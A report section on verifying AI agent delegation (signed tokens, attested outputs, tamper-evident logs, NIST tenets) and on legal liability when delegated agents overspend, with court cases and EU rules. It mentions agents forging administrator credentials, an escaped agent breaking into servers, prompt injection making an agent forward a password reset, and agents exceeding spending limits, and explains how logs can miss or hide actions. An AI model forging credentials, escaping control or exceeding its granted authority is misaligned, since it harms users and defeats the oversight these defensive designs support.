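*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over several exchanges. Two companies can therefore both follow the standard and still be unable to check each other's chains. The draft proposes such rules.

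### Authenticated delegation

A service may need to know more than two names. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, argue that it should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed. Their position paper builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for logging in, and uses three credentials:

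- a user token, which Alice's login provider issues after she has proved her identity;
- an agent token, which identifies the agent that she has registered with the provider and can describe its properties and limitations;
- a delegation token, in which Alice authorises that agent to do particular tasks.

The service can check the tokens with the login provider. In one example from the paper, an agent uses a doctor's ordinary login to open patient records. The records include a video with a specialist's spoken comments, but the agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes. If its credentials had included this limitation, the records system could have prompted the doctor to review the video.

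People usually describe permissions in ordinary language, which a service can't enforce directly. South and colleagues propose translating these descriptions into precise access rules that people can inspect. If Alice asks an agent to "book a train to Lyon next week for no more than 120 euros", the rules might allow purchases from one rail company, cap the total at 120 euros and expire on Sunday. The rail company or a gateway could then enforce those limits whatever the model does.

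The translation could still be wrong, as with the AWS rule that limited each refund but not the total. Alice therefore needs to check the resulting rule, because that is what the service will enforce.

### Signing what an agent sends

A token can show that an agent had permission to write to a supplier, but not whether a disputed message came from that agent, because the token is issued before the message is written. In the preprint *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) add a signed record of each output and each step of delegation between companies.

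An agent's deployer is the service that hosts it. Before the deployer's runtime releases an output, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the output. It then signs a record containing the hash, its own name, the creation and expiry times, and the agent's position in the delegation chain. The model never holds the signing key or fills in the record. Whoever receives the output can recompute the hash and check the signature.

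Suppose company A's agent delegates a task to company B's agent. In the simplest design, B signs a record that includes a hash of A's record. This exposes later changes as long as the keys remain secret. But because A doesn't have to sign the delegation, anyone who steals B's key can point to any of A's records and falsely claim that A delegated a task.

In the co-signed design, A and B both sign a description of this particular delegation. Liu and Yu prove that a thief with only B's key would have to forge A's signature to invent one, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The two designs compare as follows:

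| Stolen keys | Attacker's aim | Only B signs | A and B both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's key | Invent a delegation from A to B | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both keys | Invent a delegation from A to B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| One company's key | Rewrite the latest steps within that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A has to be online to sign. If it refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation can't go ahead.

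### Tests and costs

Liu and Yu tested these designs and a third, which can also prove facts about part of a chain. The verifier rejected all 27,000 invalid chains they gave it, including chains with a step missing or moved from another chain. They note that this confirms the code applies its rules to these kinds of changes, but does not show how strong the signatures are.

They then ran a complete task on one computer. A parent agent found a child agent, which called a tool on an MCP server and wrote an answer with a local Llama 3.1 model. Each arrangement ran 30 times:

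| Arrangement | Mean time for the task | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No signed record | 770.8 ms | none |
| Only the child's deployer signs | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Both deployers sign | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

All the signed tasks passed verification. When the researchers used only the child's key to make a false claim of delegation, the single-signature design accepted it and the co-signed design rejected it.

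Co-signed tasks took 5.5% longer than tasks without a record. Much of that difference is probably random variation, because tasks with a single signature took even longer despite involving less work. The timings of individual steps are more informative. In the co-signed design, creating the child's record took 11.6 milliseconds and full verification took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its answer.

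On three cloud servers in different data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid co-signed chains passed. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These figures exclude encrypted connections and a managed key-storage service, both of which a company would normally use.

The evidence is only as reliable as the runtimes that produce it. A compromised runtime could sign a hash of something other than what it sent. The verifier also needs a controlled list of legitimate deployers, because an attacker who can add a deployer to the list can produce valid signatures for that deployer.

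### A log that reveals changes

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the records since. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the next one. Suppose a log has three entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| e₁ | Alice allows agent 17 to pay her plumber up to 100 euros |
| e₂ | Agent 17 requests a payment of 80 euros |
| e₃ | The bank confirms the payment |

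If H is the hash function, the log stores

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

If someone changes 80 to 60 in e₂, the recomputed h₂ and h₃ will be different, and an auditor who has kept the original h₃ will notice. Unlike the chain in a macaroon, this one uses no secret key, so an intruder who controls the whole log can change e₂ and recompute the hashes from h₂ onward. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to someone outside the intruder's reach. A signature from the operator isn't enough if the operator is under suspicion.

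Someone can also hide an event by removing entries from the end of the chain. Without e₃, the first two entries still form a valid chain. An auditor can detect the removal by comparing the last hash with an outside copy, or by comparing the number of entries with the number expected. Liu and Yu include the length of the delegation chain in each signed record for this reason.

Hashes can't reveal an entry that the runtime never wrote. If the agent makes a second payment and the runtime doesn't log it, the chain has no gap, because each entry refers only to the last one written. An auditor could find the payment by comparing the log with the bank's statement. A monitor can prevent the omission by writing an entry before each payment and blocking the payment if the write fails. This requires complete mediation, since a payment that bypassed the monitor would leave no entry. The log must also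 include the bank's confirmation, because a crash after e₂ would leave a logged request for a payment that may never have happened.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, likewise recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent acts on. An agent can't write to those logs directly, and its own account of its actions is only a claim.

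### What a valid signature proves

If the cryptography is sound, a valid signature proves that someone used a particular private key on exactly these bytes. Other conclusions need further evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The key's owner signed | Nobody else could use the key |
| The person understood the grant | What the person saw before approving it |
| The agent kept to its purpose | A comparison of its actions with the task |
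| The output was harmless | An examination of its content and effects |

The administrator credentials that agents forged during the Hugging Face breach, for example, had valid signatures.

A person can also approve a grant without reading it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents that ask for permission too often will train users to click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one. Asking users to approve a whole plan would reduce the number of requests, but they would still have to understand the plan.

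Suppose a planted email causes Alice's agent to forward a password-reset message. Her delegation token is genuine, and the runtime correctly signs the forwarded message. The records can help an investigator find the agent and revoke its access, but they don't stop the message. Liu and Yu describe their system as evidence after an incident and leave prevention to other controls.

### NIST's tenets and the state of the standards

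NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in a blog post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together ask that:

- each agent have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, with a link back to whoever launched it;
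- its access be minimal, temporary and revocable;
- people become involved as the stakes rise;
- the system keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try;
- a tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, cover its actions.

NIST expects organisations to combine these measures. To stop a confused deputy, for example, a system needs delegation, minimal permissions, a policy separate from the agent and access decisions that don't vary from one run to the next. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to demonstrate agent systems built from commercially available technology and publish a practical guide.

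NIST points to existing components such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which is a standard for giving programs identities. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry details of a permission through a series of calls and help ensure that each delegation narrows that permission.

Several IETF proposals aim to fill the remaining gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines a common format for the "act" field across different kinds of token. The IETF's working copy of the profile (2026) also specifies how to tie current and earlier agents to cryptographic keys. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a broader scheme for identity and trust.

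All of these are Internet-Drafts, working documents that last at most six months and that their authors can replace at any time. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. A company that builds on either may have to change its software when the draft changes.

South and colleagues judged in 2025 that MCP offered only basic access control and lacked the identity management that delegation needs. Developers have since built authentication prototypes around it. MCP's elicitation feature asks the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to obtain a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol's guidance advises against requesting sensitive information this way, but guidance alone can't prevent it.

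Public services have similar gaps. At a webinar in November 2026, a World Bank specialist assessed how well existing digital identity systems could support agents. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports these ratings:

| Question for the service | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
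| May this person represent the company? | Weak |
| Is this action within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

### The cost to privacy

A complete chain can reveal private relationships to every service that receives it. Suppose Alice's agent asks a clinic's agent to renew a prescription, the clinic's agent contacts a pharmacy's agent, and the pharmacy's agent books a courier. If the courier receives the whole chain, it learns that Alice is a patient of that clinic, although it needs only the parcel and an address.

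Jones and colleagues advise operators to put as little personal data as possible in a token, and note that a pseudonym may be enough to represent the user. The draft by Prasad and colleagues allows disclosure of the full chain, part of it or only the current agent. With the last option, the courier would see only the pharmacy's agent. If a parcel went missing, investigators would have to ask the pharmacy or the token issuer for the earlier steps, so someone would still have to keep a record of them.

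Another difficulty is deciding how long to keep the records. According to the TechRadar article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. A log that deleted its entries after 30 days would have lost the record of the tip by then, but keeping entries longer gives a thief more personal data to steal.

Hash chains also make deletion harder. If e₂ contains Alice's address, removing it changes the entry and breaks the chain. The operator can instead keep the address in a separate file, together with a long random number, and put only a hash of the two in the log. The random number prevents someone from finding the address by hashing likely ones until one matches. If Alice asks for deletion, the operator can erase the file and the chain will remain valid, but nobody will be able to prove from the log which address the agent used.

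## Who is liable for what a delegated agent does

Signed records can prove that Alice's agent placed an order under a grant from her, but they can't establish whether she has to pay for it. If the agent exceeded its limit, a court uses the law of contracts, accidents and defective products to decide who bears the loss. Judges and legislators developed most of that law for people acting on behalf of others.

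### Authority between people

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, covers three ways in which an agent's deal with an outsider can bind the principal:

- Actual authority: the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the deal.
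- Apparent authority: the outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, because of something the principal said or did.
- Ratification: the principal learns the important facts afterwards and accepts the deal, for example by keeping the goods.

A purchasing manager's order can bind a company even if it exceeds a spending limit the company set privately. The limit removes his actual authority to place larger orders, but the seller knows only the title the company gave him.

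An AI agent fits these rules only by analogy. Under a comment in the Restatement, computer programs cannot be principals or agents and are treated as instruments of the people who use them. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear what would count as a language model's reasonable belief. A court could look at the recorded grant of authority instead.

The analogy to human agents also fails for compensation. A human agent who exceeds his authority can owe compensation to the seller for implying that he had permission and to the principal for disobeying. Software owns nothing and can't be sued, so the whole loss has to fall on the user, the seller, the deployer that hosts the agent or the developer of the model.

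### Contracts that no person reviewed

A user might argue that she made no contract at all, since no human decided to buy. US law closed off this argument long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14 has three rules:

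1. Two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for example when the individual takes a step that she knows will make the program complete the sale.
3. Other law determines the terms of the contract.

Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) contains the first two rules, and Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction*, also contains the third. An electronic agent is an automated program, not an agent in the Restatement's sense.

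Section 9 of the act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts acts of the person's electronic tools. The comment gives the example of a computer that orders goods when its stock data falls within set parameters. A purchase above the user's limit is outside the parameters, so the example doesn't settle whether that purchase is attributed to the user. Under the comment, a person can also avoid the effect of an electronic signature by proving fraud, forgery or another ground that would invalidate it.

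The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law directly addresses unexpected actions and explicitly covers systems that behave non-deterministically, as language models do. It is a template and has no legal force until a state enacts it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. Without one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not enough to escape this. Article 8, an optional provision, then limits what the other party can do with the action. That party may not rely on it if two conditions are both true:

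- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

### A limit of 500 dollars and a price of 700

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a laptop for no more than 500 dollars. It orders one for 700 from her usual shop, which charges her stored card and ships the laptop. The table shows who would likely be liable under general US principles, with Article 8 for comparison. A court could well decide differently, because judges have had few such cases.

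| | If the court treats the AI like a human agent | If the court treats the AI as the user's tool | Under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop could see the limit | The order does not bind her | She can probably cancel, because the shop had reason to know of a mistake | The shop cannot rely on the order, if she could not have expected it |
| The shop could not see the limit | The order binds her if her conduct made the agent appear authorised | The order binds her | The shop can rely on the order |
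| A stranger planted the instruction and the shop did not know | As in the row above | The order probably binds her once the shop has shipped | The shop can rely on the order |
| The shop planted the instruction | The order does not bind her | She can cancel for fraud | The shop cannot rely on the order, if she could not have expected it |

These answers apply to the whole purchase, not just the extra 200 dollars. If the order doesn't bind her, she returns the laptop and the shop refunds 700 dollars. She cannot keep it and pay 500 unless the shop agrees, because a principal who ratifies a deal has to accept all of it. So she could be liable for the full amount if she keeps using the laptop after noticing the price.

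Whether a shop "could see" the limit depends partly on how the limit is recorded. A signed token that states "500 dollars" in a format that shops routinely read is good evidence that the shop should have known. The same limit in a field that no shop's software reads is weak evidence, and the shop cannot see a limit that is only in the agent's prompt.

Article 8 could also protect users less as reports of overspending agents accumulate, because a shop can argue that any user should expect overspending. If that argument succeeds, the first condition fails and the shop may rely on the order even though it saw the limit. The user would then need another rule, such as the ordinary law of mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place.

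When a stranger plants an instruction that makes an agent order a laptop, the user and the shop are left with a loss that neither caused. US contract law usually lets the victim of a third party's fraud cancel the contract, but not if the other side knew nothing of the fraud and has already performed or relied on the deal. This exception protects a shop that has already shipped the laptop. The user can sue the attacker, if she can find him, or the company that supplied the agent. Her position would be stronger if a thief had stolen her password and placed the order himself, because the order would then be a forgery rather than an order placed by a tool she chose to use.

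When both sides use software, it is harder to say what either side "knew". Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led a program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the program's author had known. He had not known of the buyers' mistake, so the court refused to treat the trades as void. That program followed fixed rules, whereas the author of a shopping agent built on a language model has much less idea of what it will order, so his knowledge is a poorer guide to what his side "knew".

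### Three court cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The chatbot linked to a page that stated the opposite, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed him, and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but it is a clear example of a company being held liable for what its software told a customer.

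*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. The claim is that Workday itself was the agent, so the ruling does not depend on treating software as a legal agent. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Both rulings are preliminary, and neither decides whether the software discriminated.

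*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough to let an AI agent into someone else's website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the browser communicates with Amazon.

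Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. About a week later, an appeals panel suspended the ban (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026)).

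On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, because the user does so with the assistant's help. It did not decide whether a customer's permission can replace Amazon's. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and they read the ambiguous statute in the defendant's favour, as courts do with criminal laws.

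The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the decision suggests that a developer is not automatically responsible for what its agent does. Wilson Sonsini warns against reading the decision too broadly because it depends on how this tool worked. The fact that decided the appeal would not hold for an agent that logged in from the developer's own servers.

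If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also be breaking its rules. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to control access through its customer terms. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees a risk that users will accidentally become liable if they have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there. But he also asks why the law should ignore a site owner's clear refusal.

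On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the district judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The case has not reached a final judgment.

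None of these three cases involves an agent that spent more than its user allowed. The Ninth Circuit said there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 statute has ruled out the kind of argument Air Canada tried. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

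The statute alone doesn't make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and the defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the laptop buyer sued the deployer in California, the deployer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it could point out that she had ignored a setting that would have enforced her limit.

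### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a defect without having been careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

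Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of data |
| Turns off the heating, so that pipes burst in a home | Yes, as damage to property |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Pays 700 dollars for a laptop instead of 500 | No, because the loss is purely financial |

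The directive therefore doesn't help with most failures of a spending limit. It is more useful when prompt injection causes physical damage or destroys personal data. A court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when it decides whether a product is defective, and an outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, the court can presume one, provided the victim shows that it is likely.

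Each member state has to write these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive does not directly impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim who sues a developer has to rely on the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The national versions can also differ, because states have some freedom to decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

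A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's rules on fault.

### User, deployer or developer

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), propose applying agency law to software even though it isn't a person. The user would be liable for deals the agent makes within its actual or apparent authority. This protects sellers, who cannot see what instructions the user gave the agent, and gives users a reason to choose their agents carefully. But a user cannot inspect the model or predict which sentence on a web page will mislead it, so she may pay for a failure she could not have prevented.

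*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, recommends holding operators liable without fault for technology that can cause significant harm in public spaces. It defines the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. For an AI agent, this will often be the deployer, who chooses the tools and checks. But the deployer shares control with the developer, who trains the model, and the user, who writes the request. The report would hold the operator with more control liable. That rule is sensible for a serious accident, but establishing who had more control is expensive in a dispute over 200 dollars.

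In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, with punitive damages to account for disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards. Otherwise, he argues, developers will take risks that fall on others. The argument is much weaker for everyday losses, because the developer of a general model doesn't know what permissions each customer will grant. If developers had to pay for every overspent budget, users and deployers would have less reason to set limits.

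In the laptop example, the deployer is the best party to hold liable, provided that the user gave it the spending limit in a form its software could enforce. The deployer could have compared the price with the limit before sending the order, which is far easier than training a model never to overspend. The case for holding the developer liable is stronger when the harm comes from an ability of the model that no reasonable deployer could have anticipated or contained.

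### Settling the loss in advance

The simplest solution is to prevent the dispute. If the user gives the agent a payment card with a 500-dollar limit, the bank declines the 700-dollar charge. But the card limits each payment rather than the total the agent agrees to pay. An agent could accept seven monthly instalments of 100 dollars, and the user might owe the rest even after the card stops working. The limit has to apply to the total commitment, as in the travel contract from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*.

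The parties can also agree on how to check an order. A shopping network could require every shop to read the user's signed limit and reject anything above it. UNCITRAL's Article 7 would give effect to an agreed procedure for attributing orders. Under Section 10 of the UETA, if only one party follows an agreed procedure for detecting errors, that party can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. A shop that skipped the check would then bear the loss.

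Automatic refunds suit overspending because software can compare the price with the limit, though it cannot judge as easily whether a laptop was unsuitable. The user has to return the laptop to get the refund. If the deployer just repaid the extra 200 dollars, a user who wanted a 700-dollar laptop could set a limit of 500 dollars, induce the agent to overspend and claim the difference.

Deposits and insurance ensure that money is available. Suppose a deployer handles 100,000 purchases a month, and one in 1,000 exceeds its limit by an average of 200 dollars. The expected cost is

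100 × 200 = 20,000 dollars a month,

or 20 cents per purchase, which a small fee could cover. But agents that share a model can all fail in the same way. If one planted instruction on a popular product page misled 5,000 of them in an afternoon, the cost would be a million dollars, or 50 months of fees. An insurer would have to hold reserves for such a day, and might limit or exclude the cover.

None of these arrangements binds anyone who didn't agree to it. Workday and its customers can agree on which of them will pay if the screening software discriminates, but a rejected applicant can still sue whichever of them the law makes responsible. The owner of a server that an escaped agent breaks into, as in the intrusions of July 2026, can likewise sue whoever is legally responsible. An agreement between the companies only determines who reimburses whom, and is worth little if the company that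 promised to pay is bankrupt.

Some rights also remain even if the user agrees to give them up. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability under the EU directive by contract. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, so a European buyer could usually return the 700-dollar laptop whatever her agent had agreed to, and might lose only the cost of sending it back. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse breaking a legal duty unless the law provides otherwise.

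US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority. The Ninth Circuit held under the hacking statute that an AI agent is only a tool, which helped Perplexity. If the same is true under card law, no other person used the card, so the limit may not apply and Perplexity's users could have to pay the full charge.
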